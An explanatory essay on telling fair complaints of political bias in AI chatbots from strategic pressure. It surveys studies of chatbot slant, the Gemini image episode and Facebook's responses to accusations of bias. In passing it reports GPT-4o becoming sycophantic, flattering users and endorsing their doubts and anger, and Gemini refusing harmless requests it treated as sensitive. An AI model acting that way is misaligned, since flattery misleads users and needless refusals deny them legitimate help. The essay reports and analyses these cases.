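# Telling fair complaints of political bias in AI models from strategic pressure

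## What a bias complaint is and why its motive is hard to read

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. A bias complaint is a public or private claim that a model, or the company that runs it, treats one political side unfairly. Conservatives in the United States complain that the leading chatbots lean left. Liberals complain that AI companies are changing their policies to please the Trump administration. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, concludes that both criticisms have merit. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator that polices consumer fraud, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the dispute, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI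 Chatbots* (2026).

In an invented case, a state senator who opposes rent control asks a chatbot for a speech against it and gets four hedged paragraphs, the last a warning about homelessness. She then asks for a speech in favour and gets a full page of confident prose with no warning. She posts both answers, writes that the company has rigged its product against her party, and demands a correction before the election in six weeks. The developer can change the model, leave it alone, or wait until someone has checked. Her screenshots may reveal a slant, meaning a consistent tilt towards one political side that neither the facts nor the user's request explains. They may also be the worst pair out of forty attempts, and she gains from a friendlier chatbot in either case.

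### Where a model's politics comes from

If the tilt is real, it entered at one of four points: the training text, post-training, the system prompt or the filters.

A model starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In the collections that outsiders can inspect, that text leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six open training sets and found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The stances in the documents tracked those of the models trained on them, with an average correlation of 0.88 over eight policy issues, though Ceron and colleagues note that this does not show the text caused the stances. An experiment in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) comes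 closer to showing causation. The researchers further trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, holding everything else constant. The Wikipedia copy, like the original, moved more readily toward the positions of left-wing users than those of right-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to right-wing users.

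Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People, or AI models standing in for them, rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. On some questions this step seems to matter more than the text the base model learned from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and finished versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers, asking each which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a made-up incident. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no measurable preference about China before post-training, but afterwards favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's home country.

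Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal, and Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found something similar in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the idea and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version gave a neutral summary in both cases, but it still had the internal pattern that separates Republican from Democratic text. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports the same shift towards neutrality in three model families. In Google's Gemma, post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1%. These results are all consistent with the leanings coming from the pretraining text and post-training strongly affecting which of them a user sees.

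The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and that users don't normally see. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to be even-handed and then reinforcing this with a system prompt. Filters are separate from the model and can block a question before the model receives it or change an answer before the user sees it. Companies set them very differently. In tests reported in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, while ChatGPT let most of them through.

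A system prompt takes minutes to change. In February 2025 an xAI employee, without asking anyone, told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users found the instruction because xAI let people view its prompts, and that the company then removed it. That May, another unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when someone asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI afterwards posted the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a company keeps its prompts private, users can see only the strange answers.

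Changing a model through post-training is slower than editing its system prompt. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, each with new post-training. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but the model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, then needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of the model.

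Changing the training text is the slowest way to change a model, since a new base model takes months, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, and that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A developer can switch on a filter quickly because it needs no retraining. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a refusal, usually with no sign of what triggered it.

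As Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an outside observer therefore usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. The senator can show that two answers differ, but she cannot see whether the company rigged them, and her charge that it did could be wrong even if the gap is real.

### True or false, sincere or strategic

Her post raises two questions that people often merge. The first is whether the chatbot really gives weaker help to opponents of rent control. The second is whether she believes it does or is applying strategic pressure, which means complaining, suing or threatening in order to move a model's answers her way, whether or not the complaint is true. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because both sincere and strategic complaints can be true or false. A defender of the company who decides that the chatbot must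 be fine because her staff timed the post for a debate makes the same mistake as supporters who decide that it must be slanted because she is truly angry.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The claimant is sincere** | The senator noticed the gap while drafting a speech. Repeated requests produce it again. | She asked once, got an unlucky pair of answers and took it for design. Repeated requests come out even. |
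| **The claimant is strategic** | Her staff spent days hunting for something to use, found a real gap and saved it for the week of the debate. | Her staff made forty attempts, saw thirty-nine even pairs and posted the fortieth. |

A complaint of bias can be strategic and still be true, as even critics of such complaints admit. A July 2026 opinion piece in The New Republic describes conservative complaints about chatbots as a pressure campaign carried over from newspapers and social media, but it also concedes that chatbots do lean left, at least by the measures available.

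Sincere complaints of bias can be false. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, studied supporters of each side in the 1997 Teamsters union strike against the parcel company UPS and found that both groups judged neutral news coverage to be biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. *Is Bad News Biased?* (2020) describes a milder form, in which the two sides agree on which way a report leans but disagree on how far. Hershey (2022), in *Republicans and Democrats see news bias only in stories that clearly favor...*, reports that partisans notice a slant when it plainly helps their opponents but miss one that helps their own side. Many sincere complaints are therefore only weak evidence that an AI model is slanted, since even a fair answer can anger partisans.

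The strike supporters were judging the same newspaper coverage, so their opposite verdicts could not both be right. Chatbot users, however, may not be getting the same answer. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differed only in the political identity they revealed. On abortion, Grok accommodated only conservatives, while Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost no one else. Two people from opposing parties could therefore make contradictory complaints about the same chatbot and both describe accurately what they saw.

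### Working the refs

Strategic complaining is usually called "working the refs", after the coach who protests a call in the hope that the next one goes his way. The standard political source is Rich Bond, chairman of the Republican Party in 1992, who told the Washington Post that there was "some strategy" to his party's attacks on the press. Bond coached children's basketball and Little League baseball, and he said that great coaches work the refs: "Maybe the ref will cut you a little slack next time." The Seattle Times' *Gop's `Coaches' Work The Media `Refs'* (1992), an August column, reports that Bond had been showing journalists at the party's convention a Houston Chronicle headline about the vice-president, "Quayle Tries to Play Up Martyr Role", as proof of bias.

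Critics have quoted the remark ever since as a confession, but it falls short of one. Reason pairs it with another comment Bond made during the same campaign, that everyone knew whom the media wanted to win and it was not George Bush. Bond could have believed that and also known that saying it loudly was useful. The remark also does not help anyone decide whether the headline was fair, which depends on what Quayle did and how the paper covered his opponents.

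Even people who agree that complaints of bias are used as a tactic disagree about whether those who make them are sincere. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, accuses conservatives of a decades-long campaign to bully reporters, but adds that they sincerely believe the press is against them. *Faith-based Journalism*, published in The Nation, which is further left, argues that the hostility is staged, at least among the intelligent, and that consultants who complain to win better coverage "don't need to believe their own charges". Both magazines were judging the same movement's motives from its behaviour alone.

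People on every side accuse the press of bias. During the 2008 presidential race, the Los Angeles Times' *Working the refs* called the practice a time-honoured tradition and quoted an adviser to John McCain, the Republican candidate, on the need to "call fouls" over the press's kindness to Barack Obama. In the same race, The National quoted a critic who objected that reporters were repeating McCain's own slogans, such as "maverick". Outside the Beltway's *The Media is Biased Against Us!* grants that the old Republican charge had some basis, and says Democratic-leaning readers have grown more frustrated since at least 2016 with what they see as press bias against their party. The 1992 column that exposed Bond is itself a complaint of bias from the left, objecting that television networks called trade unions "special interests" but didn't use the term for big business.

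Officials can pressure AI companies with legal threats as well as complaints. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a consumer-protection claim because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Bailey had been a lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the federal government for putting similar pressure on social networks. That counts against his good faith, but whether the ranking was defensible depends on the presidents' records, not on who complained or why.

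### The two possible errors

The developer must decide whether to act on the senator's complaint without knowing her motive. It can make a mistake either by changing a fair model or by leaving a slanted one alone.

If a complaint changes a fair model, it mostly harms people who never heard of the complaint. The New Republic describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who uploaded a ballot with 61 candidates for governor to Claude, asked which of them fitted his values and was done in half an hour. A voter like him has no earlier answer to compare with the one he gets. The side that did not complain loses the fair treatment it had. The next complainant also learns that complaining works, as many people already have from social media platforms.

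If the developer doesn't fix a slanted model, users on the disfavoured side keep getting weaker help. Others, including people who agree with the slant, keep mistaking slanted answers for neutral ones. The disfavoured users may suspect a slant, but each of them sees only their own conversations and can rarely prove a pattern. Over time, the developer also loses the trust of roughly half the public.

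OpenAI's sycophancy episode involved a version of both errors, though it had nothing to do with party politics. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believes helped push the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in its trial liked it, favouring the louder signal over the testers' quieter but correct complaint.

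A developer that demands more proof before changing a model will spoil fewer fair models but leave more slanted ones in place. Only a better test of the claim reduces both errors. Some people think the slant is already clear, so they believe the complaints are largely right and developers should correct it. Others worry more about the pressure and regard yielding to it as itself a bias. A third group considers only whether the claim is true, regardless of who makes it.

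## The view that the complaints are largely right and the slant should be corrected

People who want the slant corrected start with the models' reach, since a tilt in one widely used chatbot can affect far more people than a tilt in one newspaper. David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, told Fox News that "Silicon Valley's shiny new toys can no longer be considered neutral". Matthew Burtell, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*, "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left."

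The first half of that line has experimental support. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from one of three versions of ChatGPT: the ordinary model, one with a liberal bias, or one with a conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean in the direction of its bias than those who used the ordinary model. Because the researchers slanted these versions deliberately, the experiment shows that a slanted chatbot can influence people's political decisions, but not how much the slant in commercial chatbots does.

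Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes a less partisan case. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, he estimates from a survey that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. He argues that people treat a chatbot as an adviser, which may make them more open to its political cues than to a broadcaster's. He also argues that they cannot easily see the assumptions behind an answer.

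On this view, complaints report a real fault in the model, though users can describe only the answers they see. Burtell and Mahmood (2026), in *AI Transparency*, would give users more information by having Congress require the largest developers to publish the values they train for, the changes they make in post-training and the results of their neutrality tests. They do not want officials to "dictate where AI companies set the ideological dial". Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, also wants companies to state their value systems.

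Media Research Center (2026) adds that many users don't recognise the slant. It bases this on interviews with more than 50 chatbot users in the United States and India, who generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. But people can trust a chatbot and still notice its slant, and Americans who compare answers side by side do notice it.

### What 10,007 Americans saw

Hall tested this with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer, also of Stanford. Other researchers had given models political quizzes, which Hall thinks are too unlike ordinary use. His team instead put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The subjects included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The team then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to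 10,007 Americans, who judged their political slant. They made 180,126 assessments in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents judged nearly all the models' answers left-leaning. They judged one widely used model's answers left-leaning on 24. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was larger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. On average, respondents' ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

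Like Republicans, many Democrats saw a slant in answers that favoured Democrats, without knowing whose model had written them. Their judgments are the strongest evidence, because partisans tend to overlook a slant that helps their own side. If only Republicans had seen it, their politics might have explained the result.

Hall's team repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. All of them except Google's Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Musk's Grok scored furthest left, even though Musk campaigns against "woke" AI. That result counts against the popular explanation that the slant comes from the left-wing people who run the technology companies. Dan Schneider, a vice-president of the Media Research Center, gives this explanation in NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025).

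One question asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that removing it "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this answer as left-leaning and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Each model had given more weight to some values than to others, and Hall stresses that neither had made a factual mistake.

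The researchers also tried to correct the slant by adding a short instruction to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. A Google model with this instruction gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty and noted that the states remain divided. The correction is easy to apply, since a developer could put such a line in its system prompt. However, the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and a slant rating can't show whether a model argued the other side's case properly or merely sounded cautious.

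Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think their respondents were simply mistaking facts for slant, because most of the topics involve trade-offs between values that facts cannot settle, and because members of both parties and independents saw slant across many topics. But they warn that perceived slant is only one of several criteria a company might use. Hall told Harrison that the team next planned to test questions with clear factual answers, where a purely factual tone might strike people as biased.

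### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested six newer models by examining the content of their answers rather than asking the public to rate them. The newspaper asked each model the same political questions and limited answers to 30 words. It sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the shares reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

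| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini and Claude presented both sides in all their other answers. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer just once. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more purely left-leaning ones. Arya also leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as a product of "Christian values and conservative principles".

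A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, and GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers less often without it. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. But the limit does not explain the gap between models, because Gemini had the same limit and included both sides in 93% of its answers.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Post scored that argument as right-leaning, but many conservatives would not recognise it as theirs, so leaving it out is not obviously unfair to them. The death penalty is a better example of bias, since most Americans have supported it for decades and both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued only against it.

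The Post and Hall's team used different judges and methods, and both found OpenAI's models among the most left-leaning and Google's the closest to neutral. That agreement makes the ranking of those two companies harder to dismiss as a product of one test. DeepSeek went from neutral in the first study to 70% one-sided in the second, but both its model and the method had changed, so we can't tell from these results which made the difference.

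Grok's results slanted the other way on one topic, transgender rights, where it gave only right-leaning arguments. This matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention. Anyone who thinks developers should correct slant should want that answer corrected too.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not accept that they favour a side. All three replied that they build their chatbots to treat political views neutrally, but that describes only what they intend.

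### How the advocacy groups chose their prompts

The Media Research Center runs much smaller tests. On October 7, 2025, during a government shutdown, its researchers asked six chatbots to name, in one word, the party more responsible for it. They asked the same about the 2013 shutdown and followed each answer with "Explain". For 2025, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok named the Republicans, while Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek named neither party. All six named the Republicans for 2013. Media Research Center (2025) calls this hypocrisy, because Republicans had attached demands to the funding bill in 2013 and Democrats did so in 2025.

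Comparing the two years was a good idea, because a model that blames whichever party makes demands should have given different answers. ChatGPT also explained its 2025 answer by claiming that Republicans had refused to pass a "clean" funding bill, when, by the group's account, Senate Democrats had voted one down. That complaint is specific enough for OpenAI to check. Meta AI, however, cited opinion polls for both years. A model that reports whom the public blames could name the Republicans twice without favouring anyone, and a one-word answer doesn't show whether a model is doing that or making its own judgement.

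The group reports one round of answers from one day, which doesn't show how often the chatbots would repeat them. Its president then overstated the result. NewsBusters' *David Bozell on Lars Larson* (2025) quotes him telling a radio host that "All blamed Republicans for the 2025 shutdown", but only three of the six chatbots (ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok) did.

In July 2025 the group had asked seven chatbots for a one-word verdict on whether each of 25 leaders, from Abraham Lincoln to Joseph Stalin, was good at the job. Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok answered "No" for Trump. Meta AI gave that answer for nobody else, not even Stalin or Mao. That result is striking and easy to retest. Grok also answered "no" for every left-of-centre world leader on the list. NewsBusters acknowledges this, but well below a headline about "woke AI" attacking Trump.

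Some of the group's prompts are leading. That October it asked whether "legacy media outlets and leftwing activists" should stop calling Trump a fascist and an antisemite, given his key role in the peace deal between Israel and Hamas. Media Research Center (2025) treated anything short of outright condemnation as bias, including Claude's answer that the matter was open to interpretation. The group reported no matching question about a Democrat, so the answers can't show that the chatbots treat the parties differently. Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and found that they largely left out its own report on his old Reddit posts. It also described no similar check on a Republican.

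Another complaint is that on four consecutive days in December 2025, ChatGPT denied the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, who was killed that September. Old training data could explain the mistake, although the Media Research Center notes that ChatGPT was citing recent articles on another subject at the time. Chatbots often get news wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. OpenAI should correct the Kirk answer whatever caused it, but showing slant would require evidence that ChatGPT makes fewer such errors about attacks on Democrats.

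The group's criticism of OpenAI's own bias test is stronger. The test counted five kinds of bias, such as dismissing a user's viewpoint or covering only one side of an issue. Media Research Center (2025) objected that a chatbot could blame the wrong party for a shutdown without showing any of the five. That is a fair objection to OpenAI's definition of bias, although the group is generous in calling its own prompts "entirely neutral" when they demand a one-word verdict.

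The America First Policy Institute's evidence comes from other people's tests. Burtell told Fox News that "What we found was a general ideological bias", but his paper with Mahmood describes no tests of their own. In one test it cites, 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 political quizzes, and the exception was a model trained to lean right. In another, right-leaning outlets made up less than 1% of the news sources that AI models cited. The quizzes at least give many models the same questions, although Hall's objection to quizzes applies to them.

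Burtell and Mahmood cite an exchange on X as evidence that executives deliberately tilt their models. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias ChatGPT towards "better policies", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The reply could easily be a joke, and the paper cites no later change to the model.

Other conservative researchers have used broader methods. The Manhattan Institute combined four measures, among them three political quizzes and the sentiment in what models write about politicians, judges and journalists. The American Enterprise Institute had five chatbots rate 26 think tanks on 12 criteria, and Media Research Center (2025) reports that left-of-centre institutions consistently scored higher. A study like this doesn't depend on one unrepresentative prompt, but it can't show that the ratings are unfair without an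 independent measure of the quality of each think tank's research.

### The Gemini images

Burtell and Mahmood open their paper with a complaint that was right. In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. By February 21, users were posting its pictures of the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. It also drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and female popes. It often refused to draw white people but would draw Black, Hispanic or Asian people, as the Media Research Center found when it tried each in turn.

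Many people who spread Gemini's pictures had political or commercial reasons to welcome them. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to admit that white people exist. One commentator called trying to get a picture of a white man a "new game". Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Musk, whose company sells a competing chatbot, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". These motives did not make the pictures any more accurate. Anyone could check the complaints by comparing the pictures with a portrait of George Washington, or by asking Gemini for a picture of a Black teacher and then a white one.

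Google stopped the tool from drawing people on February 22. The next day Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for someone walking a dog would not always produce the same ethnicity. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* notes that other companies' tools had drawn criticism for showing mostly white people in professional roles. But Google's tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for historical figures. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

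Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that "we got it wrong". Michigan Public (2024) lists the changes he promised, including new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Burtell and Mahmood write that Google replaced the model within three weeks. But Google only began to restore pictures of people in late August, with a new image model, Imagen 3 (*New in Gemini*). At first, they were available only to paying users in English. Google told Quartz that it had improved its evaluation sets and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail.

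Google looked for the cause, found that part of the complaint was true, and spent six months on the repair. If it had only wanted to quiet its critics, it could have switched off the diversity tuning and relaunched within days. The complainants' larger claim, that Google was hostile to white people, does not follow from the pictures, because an instruction with poorly set limits would have produced the same pictures.

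Burtell and Mahmood also argue that Google's choices came to light only because they were "too clumsy with basic historical fact", and that the same impulses shape political answers, which readers can't check against a historical portrait. This is a reasonable warning about hidden slant, but it was a poor prediction about Google, since Gemini's political answers came out closest to neutral in both Hall's study and the Post's. Google may have learned from the episode, or its image tuning may never have been a good guide to its text answers.

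### Perceived slant and unfair treatment

The main objection to this view is that an answer can seem slanted without being unfair. The Decoder points out that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with the scientific consensus, so an accurate answer counts as left-leaning. Public ratings have the same weakness, because if most Americans believed something false, an answer that corrected them could look biased to members of both parties. Neutral answers can also favour the status quo, which Hall concedes is itself a slant.

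Hall replies that trust across parties is itself worth having. He writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that "there is no ground truth" on contested political questions, so someone must choose the default. He would rather the public chose it than governments or a few chief executives. He also thinks people will not believe companies that grade their own models. Hall discloses that he advises Meta on unrelated matters. His data suggest that a correction would not favor one party. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other party did, but both groups, and independents, rated answers without a slant highest.

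This is a good reply for questions like the death penalty, where people who agree on the facts still disagree. But where the evidence is overwhelming, Hall thinks a model should state the conclusion even if some users dislike it. His example of misplaced neutrality also comes from Gemini in February 2024. A user asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and the chatbot left it to each person to decide.

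Campaigners can also influence public trust. Hiding the models' names, as Hall's team did, keeps respondents from marking down a brand they have heard attacked, but it cannot stop a long campaign from changing what they regard as slanted. A developer that adjusted its model whenever the ratings fell could reward such a campaign, even if the model's answers had not changed.

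## The view that complaints are a tactic and yielding to them is a bias

Many critics of bias campaigns believe that social media companies have already rewarded this kind of pressure and that AI companies will do the same. Roose, in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, argues that pressuring companies with accusations of bias can be effective. He cites two decisions that critics saw as surrender to the right, YouTube's in 2023 to allow more election denial and Meta's in 2025 to end its fact-checking programme. AI companies now face similar pressure from the Trump administration, and Roose suspects that they may also find it easier to give in than to fight.

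The argument is that if complaining wins concessions, the side that complains most gets the most favourable system, and the other side learns to complain more. This can happen even if every complaint is true. Suppose a chatbot has twenty faults, ten that hurt conservatives and ten that hurt liberals. Conservatives campaign about theirs, liberals keep quiet, and the developer fixes only the faults it hears about. All ten corrections are real, but a chatbot that treated the two sides evenly is now slanted, because every remaining fault hurts liberals.

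People who hold this view regard yielding as itself a bias. They need to show only that the company's response depended on who was complaining, not that the complaint was false. A former member of Facebook's integrity team, which worked on misinformation and hate speech, told the Financial Times that the company's leaders seemed to care more about "not appearing biased than actually not being biased". The former employee added that the leaders' efforts to appear unbiased often made the actual bias worse, according to *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*, the report as carried by The Irish Times.

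### Four signs of capitulation

Capitulation means changing a system to quiet a complainant rather than to fix a confirmed fault. Timing alone can't prove it, since a company that fixes a real fault also acts after the complaint. Four other signs are more useful.

The plainest sign of capitulation is that nobody checked the claim. If a developer rewrites its rent-control answers the morning after the senator's post, without running her two requests again, it can't know whether there was anything to fix. Another sign is that the staff who deal with government made the decision. Their job is to keep officials content, which gives them a reason to yield whether or not the complaint is right. Capitulation is also more likely if the company made the change despite its own evidence against the complaint, such as tests that found even treatment. The last sign is that the company based the change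 on whom it would help, aiming to satisfy the senator rather than to make the answers fair.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Lobbyists may know things about a country's politics that engineers don't, and a company may look at who loses from a change in order to catch a mistake. Companies also hold most of the evidence. Facebook is the best-documented case because so many of its employees leaked documents or talked to reporters. But most of those employees thought it was too lenient towards the right, and they chose what to pass on.

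### Trending Topics in 2016

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published an anonymous editor's account of Trending Topics, Facebook's list of popular news subjects. An algorithm proposed the subjects and human reviewers approved them. The editor said that staff routinely kept certain sites and topics off the list, and many of those sites leaned conservative. Ingram (2016), in *Facebook and the News*, describes the reaction. The head of the Republican National Committee criticised Facebook, and the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, John Thune, asked to question its staff. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a full investigation and said he would invite leading conservatives to talk.

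Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), reported in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* that the company had investigated the claim by interviewing current and former reviewers and analysing their decisions. Investigators found that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates", and that most of the subjects they had supposedly suppressed had appeared on the list several times. Stretch added that the company could not fully rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

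Facebook changed the feature anyway, retraining the reviewers and dropping the lists of news outlets, including a top ten, that it had used to find topics and judge their importance. Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In ‘Trending Topics’* (2016) opened by reporting that Facebook was dropping the top-ten list even though its internal probe had found no bias.

Facebook had a reason for the change, even though it looks like yielding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* quotes Facebook's admission that its guidance before July 2015 had "prevented or delayed" topics that major news organisations weren't covering. Such a rule could hold back a story that began on small conservative sites, even if no reviewer intended it. Equal approval rates wouldn't necessarily rule out this problem, because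 Facebook had also used a list of news feeds to help generate the topics reviewers saw. Thune was also right that Facebook had relied on human judgement more than it had acknowledged.

The case that Facebook capitulated is weak, because it investigated the complaints, published its findings and made changes that applied to every outlet. The main reservation is that Facebook investigated itself, and only later brought in an outsider, the former Republican senator Jon Kyl, to review complaints of anti-conservative bias.

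The episode may have mattered more for what Facebook was afraid to do afterwards. A former employee who worked on the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts each user sees, told Mother Jones that the company had made a new limit clear: "we can't do a ranking change that would hurt Breitbart", a right-wing news site. The limit applied even to changes that would improve the feed.

### The News Feed change of 2017 to 2018

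In late 2017 Zuckerberg asked his engineers to make the News Feed less heated. They were to show more posts from friends and family, less news overall, and more from outlets that users rated as trustworthy. Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, used former employees' accounts to piece together what happened next. In tests, the plan sharply cut the reach of several right-wing sites, including the Daily Wire, the Daily Caller and Breitbart. Republican lobbyists in Facebook's Washington office objected. They worked under Joel Kaplan, the vice-president for global public policy and a former aide to George W. Bush.

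In January 2018 the engineers came back with a version that did less harm to conservative sites and more to progressive ones. Executives saw bar charts for about a dozen publishers, which showed the Daily Wire gaining and Mother Jones losing. Zuckerberg approved the change.

The Wall Street Journal had reported the same basic story in October 2020, also citing unnamed people. In the passage TheWrap quotes, policy executives worried about an "outsize impact" on the right, and engineers then redesigned the change. Facebook replied, "We did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers." It added that many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure the company could explain the reasoning to any publisher. Facebook would not discuss the slides, and it did not deny in its reply that executives knew which publishers would gain.

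If the former employees are right, lobbyists pushed for the redesign and the company judged it by whom it would help. One former employee said that Facebook had singled out Mother Jones "to balance the ledger". Engineers should review any change that hurts one side so much more than the other, and the review should ask whether the ranking misjudged the sites on that side. In the reported account, nobody found such an error, and the engineers moved some of the losses to other publishers.

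The size of the damage is harder to establish. Mother Jones says its traffic from Facebook was 37% lower in the six months after the change than in the six months before, and its editor-in-chief put the cost at $400,000 to $600,000, according to Business Insider. Neither figure isolates the effect of the redesign, because even the original plan would have cut the amount of news in the feed. Isolating it would require an estimate of what Mother Jones would have lost under the original plan, which might be in the slides.

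It is also uncertain whether right-wing sites gained. The Daily Wire's co-chief executive said that its traffic fell in October 2017, began to recover in December and showed no "pronounced" change in January. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, compared engagement before and after the redesign. According to Mother Jones's summary, right-wing sites had, if anything, more engagement afterwards, but that doesn't show that the redesign caused any increase.

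### Alex Jones in 2019

In April 2019 Facebook was preparing to ban Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site Infowars, who had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Staff also wanted to remove other users' posts praising him, and an existing rule allowed them to. Mark Zuckerberg overruled them, so Facebook banned Jones but let his followers keep praising him and sharing his claims. An unnamed former policy employee said, "Mark personally didn't like the punishment, so he changed the rules." BuzzFeed News reported this from internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, and Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?* reprints part of the report, including the quote.

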